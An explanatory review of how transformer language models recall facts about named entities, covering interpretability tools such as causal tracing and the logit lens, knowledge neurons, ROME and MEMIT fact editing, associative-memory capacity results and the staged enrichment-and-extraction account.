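# How language models retrieve and relate facts about named entities

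## How a transformer answers a question about a person, and how researchers look inside

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large collections of writing to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. In the process, they also learn facts. Given the prompt "The profession of Marie Curie is", a model will typically continue with "physicist". The prompt does not contain that word, so the fact has to come from the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Interpretability researchers measure and alter the numbers inside a network while it runs to try to work out how it retrieves such facts.

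Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple. The subject is the named entity (Marie Curie), the relation is what the prompt asks about her (profession), and the attribute, which many papers call the object, is the answer (physicist). Curie was also a chemist, came from Warsaw and spent her career in Paris. A model that stores all these attributes in its weights still has to produce the one that fits the relation. An explanation of recall therefore has to cover both how Curie's attributes get from the weights into the computation and how the model produces the right one at the end of the prompt.

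### From the prompt to the next word

The models in this literature are transformers, as are practically all current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For the Curie prompt, the tokens might be "The", "profession", "of", "Marie", "Cur", "ie", "is". The model computes something at each of these seven positions, and two matter most here. The name position is the last token of the name ("ie"), which papers call the last subject token. The final position is the last token of the prompt ("is"), from which the model makes its prediction.

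At every position the model holds a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. It starts out as a fixed vector for the token and then passes through a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, two older models on which much of the early work ran. Each layer adds to the vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

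$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its MLP layer adds. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream.

Each layer has many attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream. The MLP layer is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. It contains many units called neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the output in proportion to how active it is.

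After the last layer $L$, the model takes the vector at the final position $N$ and forms its dot product with an output vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$s(t) = x_N^{L} \cdot u_t$$

The result $s(t)$ is the token's score, or logit. A softmax function turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities. The model answers "physicist" when that word, or its first fragment, has the highest score. Both formulas omit a normalization step that rescales the vectors.

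An MLP layer cannot move information between positions, so whatever the final position receives about Marie Curie must come through attention heads. The model could produce her profession at the name position, and heads could then carry it to the final position. Heads could instead carry only her identity, and MLP layers at the final position could supply the profession. Or the matrix inside a head could turn "Curie" into "physicist" as the head copies the information. The architecture also allows a mixture of these mechanisms.

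### What the order of the words changes

An attention head can use information only from its own position and earlier ones, so the position of the name in the sentence matters. In "Marie Curie worked as a", the name comes first, so the vector at the name position cannot depend on the relation and would be identical if the prompt continued with "was born in" instead. The model therefore has to select her profession over her birthplace at a later position. In "The profession of Marie Curie is", the word "profession" comes before the name, so the layers at the name position could already favour her profession.

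Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give direct evidence in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* that earlier words change the name's vector. Their prompts begin with a year, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and the right answer depends on the year. They took the vector at the name position from a run with one year and inserted it into a run with another. In all four models they tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the score of the first year's answer rose, the score of the second year's answer fell, and the scores of other years' answers barely moved. The change was mostly specific to the person, since a general "year" component estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The experiment shows that the vector at the name position can be specific to the question when the relevant words come before the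 name, but a year is not a relation, so it does not establish how "profession" affects the vector for "Marie Curie".

Geva and colleagues checked whether the order of the name and the relation affected their results in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by comparing prompts that open with the name to prompts that do not. Information from the name reached the final position in the same range of layers in both groups. When the relation came first, cutting the final position off from the relation words harmed predictions more, and did so across more layers. They attributed this to such models' heavy dependence on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. They tested when the information moves, but not whether the vector at the name position holds the same information under both orders. The claim that this vector contains many attributes before any selection is therefore best supported for prompts that open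 with the name.

The left-to-right rule also explains why researchers focus on the last token of a name, which is the first position with access to the whole name. This convention mostly holds up, but Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, show that for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" the decisive token is "Mitsubishi". Single-token names are another exception. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) tested 100 sentences with such names and found, in every model, a larger causal effect at the token right after the name. The proposed explanation is that a one-token name has too few positions for the information to build up, so part of the processing moves to the next token.

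### Tools and their limits

Niwa and colleagues' swap is an example of activation patching. Suppose a model answers "physicist" for Marie Curie and "painter" for Frida Kahlo. A researcher runs both prompts and saves the internal vectors, then reruns the Kahlo prompt, replacing one vector, at one layer and one position, with its counterpart from the Curie run. If the answer changes from "painter" to "physicist", that vector carries information that affects the answer. Causal tracing, the variant that Meng and colleagues introduced, needs no second person. It adds random noise to the input vectors of the name until the model no longer gives the right answer, restores one clean vector, and measures how much of the probability of "physicist" returns. According to Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, restoring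 a vector in a damaged run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while damaging a vector in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. These two tests can give different results for the same vector.

Rai and colleagues stress that patching in noise or zeros can push the network into states that did not occur in training, and the output may collapse for that reason alone. The measured effect also depends on how researchers score the answer, which a later section discusses. Nor can they tell from a successful patch what information the vector contained. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched the position of the input word in prompts such as "The capital of France is", in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The answer switched in 90 to 100 percent of cases even in the earliest layers, where the vector can hold little more than the word itself. Replacing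 "France" with "Japan" in those layers is close to retyping the prompt, so the switch is not evidence that the model has already retrieved "Tokyo".

Attention knockout tests whether information passes directly from the name to the final position. A researcher sets the relevant attention weights to zero for all heads in a range of layers and measures the change in the probability of "physicist". A drop means that the blocked connection mattered in those layers. The method can miss information that travelled earlier, for instance from "Curie" to the end through a word in between. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked windows of several layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), which reduces such leakage without ruling it out. The models' dependence on the first token also distorts the results. Blocking the name cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, but by only up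 to 40 percent when the first token of the prompt stayed visible.

A linear probe tests what information can be read from a vector. The researcher collects the vectors at the name position for a large number of people, labels each with the person's profession, and fits a linear classifier. If the classifier then correctly labels people outside the training set, the vectors contain the profession in a simple form. But the classifier is not part of the network, and it can succeed by using a correlate of profession that the network never uses to determine profession. Meng and colleagues say they prefer interventions because probes are dissociated from the network's behaviour.

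The logit lens (also called early decoding) takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the final scoring step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranked list of words without training a classifier. Geva and colleagues applied it to the name position in layer 22 of GPT-J and obtained "music", "wrote", "piano" and "composition" for the composer Ferruccio Busoni. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is often false in early layers. Rai and colleagues report that in BLOOM, an open model from 2022, the top word in more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input token. A refinement called the tuned lens first fits a linear correction for each layer. A word missing from the list may still be present in the vector in a form that the lens does not detect.

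Direct logit attribution follows from the two formulas above. The last vector is a sum, so the score is a sum as well:

$$s(t) = x_N^{0} \cdot u_t + \sum_{\ell} a_N^{\ell} \cdot u_t + \sum_{\ell} m_N^{\ell} \cdot u_t$$

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, split the attention term further, into one contribution for each head. A researcher can then report that a certain head raised "physicist" by two points and "painter" by half a point. The decomposition is exact if one treats the final rescaling as a constant, but it omits indirect effects. It contains only terms from the final position, so when an MLP layer writes "physicist" into the vector at the name position and a head later copies it, the decomposition attributes the whole contribution to the head. A component can also have a high contribution without helping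 to separate "physicist" from "painter", if it raises every profession equally.

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses the model itself to interpret its vectors. Researchers take the vector from the name position in the Curie run and insert it into a second prompt, for example in place of a dummy word in a request for a short description. The model's continuation describes the vector's content in words, which can be more informative than a list of single tokens. However, the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. If the vector encodes only the identity "Marie Curie", those layers can still retrieve her profession, and the output will look the same as if the vector had contained it. Some researchers break vectors down into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders and related tools, which have their own section.

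Probes, the logit lens and Patchscopes show that a researcher can extract a piece of information from a vector. They don't show that the model's answer depends on it, which only an intervention can test. Niwa and colleagues apply this rule even to attention weights. They first picked out the heads whose attention to the name changed most with the relation. Then, on held-out prompts, they deleted what those heads brought over from the name, using randomly chosen heads of similar contribution as a control. Information can also be present in a layer before it has reached the final position, where the model forms its prediction. In the early and middle layers of Agarwal's models, patching the word "France" at its own position nearly always changed the answer, while patching the final position did so in about 2.4 percent of cases. Later layers did use the country, but a probe that found it in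 the earlier layers would not show whether it had reached the final position.

### CounterFact

Many of the studies draw their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test whether one can edit a single fact in a model. Each record therefore pairs a true triple with a false attribute to insert. For Pierre Curie's field, for example, the true attribute is physics and the false one is medicine. The dataset has 21,919 records on 20,391 subjects, covering 34 relations with about 645 records each. The triples and sentence templates come from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased prompts, and every subject and attribute has an entry in Wikidata. A typical template is "___ plays the sport of". Each record also has two paraphrases of its prompt and ten prompts about other subjects that share the true attribute.

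Studies of recall mostly ignore the false attributes and use the true facts. They also discard prompts that the model gets wrong, which is sensible for finding a mechanism but means that the findings describe only successful recall. Geva and colleagues, for example, kept 1,209 queries for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They counted the first token of the answer as the attribute, so "Wash" stands for "Washington". The format allows only one correct attribute per subject and relation, which suits capitals better than football clubs or the occupation of Marie Curie, who was both a physicist and a chemist.

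### Stored attributes and attributes in the prompt

A model can also answer from facts stated in the prompt. If the prompt says "Alice is a nurse. Bob is a pilot." and then asks for Alice's profession, the model must use the text, because nothing in its weights links this Alice to nursing. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, point out that the link must then be in the internal vectors the model computes for that prompt. They found that models add matching vectors, which they call binding IDs, to a name and to its attribute. When they swapped the IDs of two attributes in LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for one name and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the other. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists in nine models. They found that models can use position in the list to find the first and last pairs, but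 position becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models rely more on the content of the pair and on direct pointers to the answer. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also reports that models find stated facts by order of mention. None of these mechanisms can answer the Curie prompt, which doesn't state a profession, so results about stated attributes need a separate test before they can be applied to attributes stored in the weights.

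### Four accounts of recall

The literature offers four main accounts of how models retrieve stored attributes. In the lookup account of Meng and colleagues, MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts, and the name serves as the key that retrieves them. In the staged account of Geva and colleagues, early layers add many attributes to the name position, the relation reaches the final position separately, and attention heads then extract the attribute that matches the relation. In the additive account, several components each raise the scores of many words, some because of the name and some because of the relation, and "physicist" scores highest because it gains from both. In the linear account, the name's vector contains the attributes in a form that, for many relations, lets one matrix and one offset turn any subject's vector into its attribute's vector.

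Many researchers hold more than one of these views. The views differ on where the attribute is computed: in MLP layers at the name position, inside the heads that carry information forward, or at the final position. They also differ on whether the model selects the requested attribute at all. In the staged account, extraction picks out the profession and not the birthplace, whereas in the additive account "Warsaw" may also get a boost but score lower than the profession. The last disagreement is about what MLP layers contribute. The lookup account treats them as the store of facts, but Niwa and colleagues found late MLP layers playing a different role, turning the year in the prompt into a preference for one candidate answer over the others.

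## The view that facts are stored in MLP layers and looked up by name

The lookup account starts from the structure of the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Each consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the first matrix as a list of keys and the second as a list of values:

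$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer. Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ (a row of $K$) and a value $v_i$ (a row of $V$), the fixed vector it adds to the output. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key. The function $f$ turns this match into the neuron's activation. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

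Suppose a layer has three neurons, vectors have three entries, and the vector at the position of the name "Marie Curie" is $x = (1, 2, 0)$.

| Neuron | Key | Match $x \cdot k_i$ | Activation | Value | Value points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 1) | "physicist" |
| 2 | (0, −1, 1) | −2 | 0 | (1, −1, 0) | "painter" |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0, 0) | "composer" |

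Only the first key matches, so the layer outputs $3 \times (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 3)$, and the residual stream becomes $(1, 2, 3)$. If each value is also the output vector of its word, the logit lens score of "physicist" at this position rises from 0 to 3, while "painter" and "composer" stay at −1. A vector of $(1, -2, 0)$ for "Frida Kahlo" would activate only neuron 2, and the layer would output a multiple of the value for "painter".

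Real neurons are less clear-cut. Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for common patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and in the upper layers mostly topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to match to words. The team checked whether each value's top-scoring word was the next word of the passage that activated the neuron most. It almost never was in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers the rate reached 3.5 percent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

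A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in the layer. The study supports the idea that MLP layers link patterns in the input to predictions. However, the patterns it found were topics and word endings, and it did not test whether a layer holds facts about particular people.

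### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that matter for individual facts. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank in a sentence and, unlike the GPT models, can use the words on both sides of it. They scored each neuron at the blank by raising its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and adding up the gradient of the correct answer's probability $P$ along the way:

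$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

For each fact, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons whose attribution score was at least a fifth of the highest and that recurred in most paraphrases of the prompt. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations.

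Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation increased it by 31 percent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The reduction is partly a result of the selection method, which uses the integral above, and that integral equals the drop in probability when a single neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues also ran tests that depend less on how the neurons were selected. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web sentences that mention both the subject and the attribute, with the attribute blanked out, compared to 0.019 on sentences collected for the subject alone. They then edited facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and adding a multiple of the new one's. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4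 percent of cases, and never when they edited random neurons instead.

They could also worsen the model's predictions across a whole relation. When they erased the values of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among facts about occupations, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text) rose by 128 percent on occupation prompts and by 4.3 percent on prompts about other relations.

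These neurons act at the blank, where BERT makes its prediction and where information about both the subject and the relation is available. The results are evidence that MLP neurons contribute to factual answers, but not that the model looks up the answer at the name. The editing method also did poorly when Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL. The new attribute scored above the true one in 28.7 percent of CounterFact cases, up from 22.2 percent in the unedited model.

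### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

The evidence for a lookup at the name comes mainly from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact they compared a clean run, a corrupted run with noise on the name (at three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors) and a restored run, which is the corrupted run with one clean vector put back. They then computed two differences in the probability of the correct answer $o$:

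$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The noise lowered the average probability by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent. Restoring a single residual stream vector, at the name position after layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Vectors at the final position in the last layers also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from them. The large effect at the name position, well before the end of the prompt, was new.

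The team separated the contributions of MLP layers and attention by restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, since restoring single layers had negligible effects. At the name position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final position, with the largest effect around layer 32 of 48.

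In another experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at the name position but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not cause this change. This suggests that the early vectors identify the subject but help the model answer only after the middle MLP layers have processed them. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) showed the same two sites, but in both models attention in the first layers at the name position had a more visible role. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights might store a larger share of the facts in these models.

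In the mechanism they proposed from these results, the middle MLP layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and produce outputs that encode its properties. These outputs add up in the residual stream at the name position, and attention heads in later layers copy the sum to the final position. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact.

### Editing one fact in one matrix

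If the account is correct, changing the right matrix should change a fact. Meng and colleagues chose the second matrix of one MLP layer, $W$, which multiplies the neuron activations to produce the layer's output. They treated the whole pattern of activations as the key $k$ and the output as the value $v$, so that $Wk = v$. By this definition, Marie Curie's key in the toy layer is $(3, 0, 0)$, and the columns of $W$ are the three value vectors. A fact can therefore depend on many neurons at once, whereas Geva, Schuster and colleagues treated each neuron as having its own key.

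Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain how a matrix can serve as a memory when all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other. One adds up the products $v_i k_i^{\top}$ for all pairs. When the sum multiplies a key $k_j$, every term vanishes except $v_j$, because $k_i^{\top} k_j$ is zero for all other keys. Keys in a real model overlap, so the matrix can only return approximate values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has found the matrix with the smallest total squared error. With the existing keys as the columns of $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, this matrix satisfies

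$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

Now a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ has to go in. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should return $v_*$ exactly while keeping the error on the old pairs as small as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W} k_* = v_*$$

The standard method for minimizing under a constraint introduces a vector of multipliers, $\Lambda$, and gives

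$$\hat{W} K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C$ for $K K^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and therefore

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}$$

The condition $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$ then determines the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The change to $W$ is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) its name. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k$, which is small when $k$ and $k_*$ have little in common. In the toy layer, with $C$ set to the identity matrix, the edit replaces the value vector of neuron 1 with $v_*/3$. That neuron is inactive for Frida Kahlo, whose activations are $(0, 2, 0)$, so her profession stays the same.

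Three quantities have to come from the model. The original keys are unknown, so the team estimated $C$ from 100,000 activation vectors computed on Wikipedia text. They computed $k_*$ by averaging activations in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the name, over short random texts that end with the name. They used gradient descent to find $v_*$, an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Pierre Curie is a". The relation therefore affects $v_*$ but not $k_*$.

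One of their edits changed Pierre Curie's area of work from physics to medicine. The edited model described him as a collaborator of the physician Joseph Lister and as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still gave the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, as astronomy, an error it had also made before the edit. Across 7,500 CounterFact records, the new attribute scored above the true one in 100 percent of cases on the original prompt and in 96.4 percent on paraphrases. On prompts about other subjects with the same true attribute, that attribute scored above the new one in 75.4 percent of cases, compared to 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer also reached 100 percent on the original prompt, but only 40.4 percent on the other subjects.

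Meng and colleagues took this combination as evidence of storage. If the edit had only linked "medicine" to the wording of one prompt, it would have failed on paraphrases, and if it had changed the relation in general, other physicists would have become doctors too. They also tried the edit at other layers and tokens, and it worked best at the last token of the name in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the largest MLP effects. Later research, cited in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), found that the layers identified by tracing are not necessarily the best ones to edit. A separate section covers this objection.

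The edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about which landmark Seattle is known for, which needs a separate edit. A memory that looks up facts by name would behave this way, since a matrix that returns "physicist" for "Marie Curie" does not automatically return "Marie Curie" for "physicist".

### Spreading edits over several layers

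ROME writes a fact into one layer, although tracing had pointed to a range of layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed a method called MEMIT that uses the whole range, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, they first find the vector that the name position should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. Then they edit the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each step they recompute the activations, because a change in one layer affects the inputs to the next. Within a layer, all new facts go in together through the update

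$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top} (C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ is the difference between the desired and the current outputs, and $C_0$ plays the role of $C$ for the old keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats both methods as solutions to the same problem, preserving old pairs while memorizing new ones. ROME requires the new pair to be exact, whereas MEMIT minimizes its error along with the others.

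After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new attribute scored higher than the true one in 98.9 percent of cases on the original prompts and 88.6 percent on paraphrases. For other subjects, the true attribute stayed ahead in 73.7 percent of cases, down from 83.5 percent before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored near 50 percent on all three measures. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method tested had trouble changing an athlete's sport. MEMIT's success fits a version of the lookup account in which several MLP layers each contribute part of a fact, as does the finding that single layers had negligible effects in tracing.

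Repeated editing still causes damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT changed GPT-J one fact at a time, accuracy on neighbouring subjects declined steadily. Such interference is expected in a memory with overlapping keys, but the decline alone does not show that overlap is the cause.

### How many facts the weights can hold

A separate line of research asks whether weight matrices could hold enough facts for this account to work. Bietti and colleagues introduced the associative-memory view of transformer weights in 2023. As *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) sets out, they replaced the MLP layer with one matrix built from products of output and input vectors:

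$$W_F = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi(u \mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^{\top}$$

Here $w_E(v)$ is the input vector of token $v$, $w_U(u)$ is the output vector of token $u$, and $\pi(u \mid v)$ is the probability that $u$ follows $v$. Because the vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, multiplying $W_F$ by $w_E(v)$ gives each possible next token a score close to its log-probability after $v$.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved how many associations such memories can hold. They give each of $N$ inputs a random vector $e_x$ of length one with $d$ entries, do the same for the outputs $u_y$, and store the correct output $f^*(x)$ for each input in

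$$W = \sum_x u_{f^*(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

This matrix could hold only $d$ associations if the vectors were exactly orthogonal, but with random vectors it can hold close to $d^2$, the number of its parameters, up to logarithmic factors. This follows from a rough estimate of the noise when the model queries the matrix with input $x$. The correct output receives a score of 1 from its own term in the sum. Each of the other terms contributes the product of two random overlaps of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about $1/d$ with a random sign. Together they add noise of about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays below 1 as long as $N$ is below $d^2$. For $d = 1{,}000$, this raises the limit from a thousand associations to roughly a million, before the logarithmic factors. An MLP with $m$ neurons can likewise store a number of associations nearly proportional to $md$.

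The result for a single matrix assumes that no two inputs share an output. Professions violate this assumption, since a model has to store "physicist" for many people. The matrix's capacity can then fall to as little as $d$. MLPs handle shared outputs better. The theorem on factual recall described next requires at least as many neurons, up to logarithmic factors, as there are facts with the same answer.

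For that theorem, Nichani and colleagues used a task with $S$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among random filler tokens, and the model must output the matching answer. They proved that a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP can answer every prompt correctly if the number of MLP parameters grows in proportion to the number of facts, $SR$, again up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that no construction can do much better in this setting. The theorem assumes that the token vectors are random and fixed, that each prompt has one answer, and that no two relations share any answers, so a city cannot be both a possible birthplace and a possible workplace. The attention layer also needs enough capacity to pick out the subject and relation from the filler.

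The theorem makes storage in MLP layers plausible but does not show that language models use it. With enough weights, attention alone can also store all the facts, so the capacity argument does not favour MLP layers. Meng and colleagues propose that GPT-2 XL's MLP layers look up the subject alone, at its name. In the theorem's construction, an attention layer instead brings the subject and relation together at the end of the prompt, and the MLP then looks up the combination.

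Nichani and colleagues also analyzed training in a simplified model with a single linear attention head. The model goes through a stage they call "hallucination", in which its output depends on the relation but not the subject. In the Curie example, a model at this stage would give every person the same probabilities over professions, based on how common each profession is as an answer.

### The view in 2026 and the choice of attribute

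The lookup account remains a standard reference point. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe associative memory as a common account of how models memorize facts, but develop an alternative in which the subject's vector already contains its attributes. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the formula of Geva, Schuster and colleagues and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the MLP layer.

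Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, illustrates a current version of the mechanism with an idealized example, "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head first brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first matrix of an MLP layer combines the two names into a feature for this particular person, and the activation function suppresses weak, accidental matches. The second matrix then outputs several stored facts, including that he plays basketball and played for the Chicago Bulls. Another head carries this information to the end of the prompt. The feature does not need its own neuron, because the second matrix can map any direction in the activations to a set of attributes. Beckmann notes that attention heads can also recall facts through the matrices that transform what they copy, but these matrices make up only a fraction of a head's weights.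 A later section covers a study that tried to find such an MLP lookup for athletes in a real model.

This version does not explain how the model picks the fact that the prompt asks for. In a prompt that opens with the name, such as "Marie Curie worked as a", the MLP layers at the name position have no access to the relation, so their output would have to include both "physicist" and "Warsaw". Meng and colleagues propose that attention heads copy the accumulated information to the final position, but copying all of it would not favour one attribute over the other. ROME does not explain the selection either, because its search for $v_*$ relies on the rest of the network to turn the new value into the right answer.

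A model could solve part of the problem by using the relation to restrict the type of answer. The answer to "worked as a" is a profession, which excludes Warsaw. Nichani and colleagues assume that relations never share answers, so this kind of restriction is enough to tell relations apart. Ravfogel and colleagues drop that assumption and point out that selecting the answer then becomes harder. For a prompt about where Marie Curie was born, Warsaw and Paris are both the right type of answer and both strongly linked to her name, so the model needs some further mechanism to choose Warsaw.

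## The view that retrieval runs in stages, from the name to the end of the prompt

The lookup account doesn't explain how a model picks one of a person's many attributes. Geva and colleagues treat this choice as a separate step. In their account, early layers add many of Marie Curie's attributes at the position of her name (enrichment). Information about the relation reaches the final position, and attention heads then bring the matching attribute there (extraction). The original evidence comes from 2023 experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and later studies have tested parts of the account on newer models.

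### Enrichment at the name position

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues first built a list of candidate tokens for each subject. They retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs per subject and kept those that contained the exact name in the text or title, on average 58 per subject for GPT-2 XL and 54 for GPT-J. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed common words, duplicates and very short fragments, which left about 1,100 candidates per subject. Then they applied the logit lens to the vector at the name position after each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these 50 tokens that appear among the candidates.

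In both models the rate rose from layer to layer and came close to 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers it was far higher than at the first token of the name, the token after the name or the final position. The input vectors of the name's tokens explain only part of this, since even the best-scoring token of each name averaged only 19.3 percent in GPT-2 XL and 28.6 percent in GPT-J. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top words at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL included "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35 they included "NHL", "Rangers", "Canucks" and "Oilers".

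The same list contained "Islanders" and "Leafs", two teams Messier never played for. A token counts as an attribute if it occurs in a paragraph that mentions the name, so the rate measures related words, not facts. The attribute needed to complete the prompt is often missing from the top 50. When attention later extracted it, its average rank at the name position was 999.5. A few very large rank numbers can inflate this average, but a high attributes rate still does not guarantee that "physicist" is near the top of Marie Curie's list.

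To find which components supply the related words, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at the name position to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLP layers reduced the rate by about 88 percent on average, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent. Results for GPT-J were similar. The findings support the lookup account's claim that MLP layers supply attributes at the name, but they suggest a larger role for the early layers than Meng and colleagues did.

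Some newer models do not follow this pattern. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated the test in 2025 on models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. It removed five layers at a time and also counted tokens close in meaning to a candidate. Early MLP layers mattered most in GPT-2 XL and most of the Llama models. Removing early attention also caused a substantial drop in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a DeepSeek model built on it, and Llama-3.2-3B. The paper concludes that Qwen-based models store many facts in early attention layers.

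Removing attention could damage enrichment even if the MLP layers stored every fact. Attention at the name position also brings "Marie" to the last token of "Curie", and without it the MLP layers would have to work from a fragment of a surname. A causal tracing test in the same paper fits this explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding the most influential attention layer at its corrupted values reduced the effect of restoring the name's vector by only 8 percent, compared to 84 percent for the most influential MLP layer. The paper attributes the small reduction to information bypassing the blocked attention layer, so the two tests do not settle which explanation is right.

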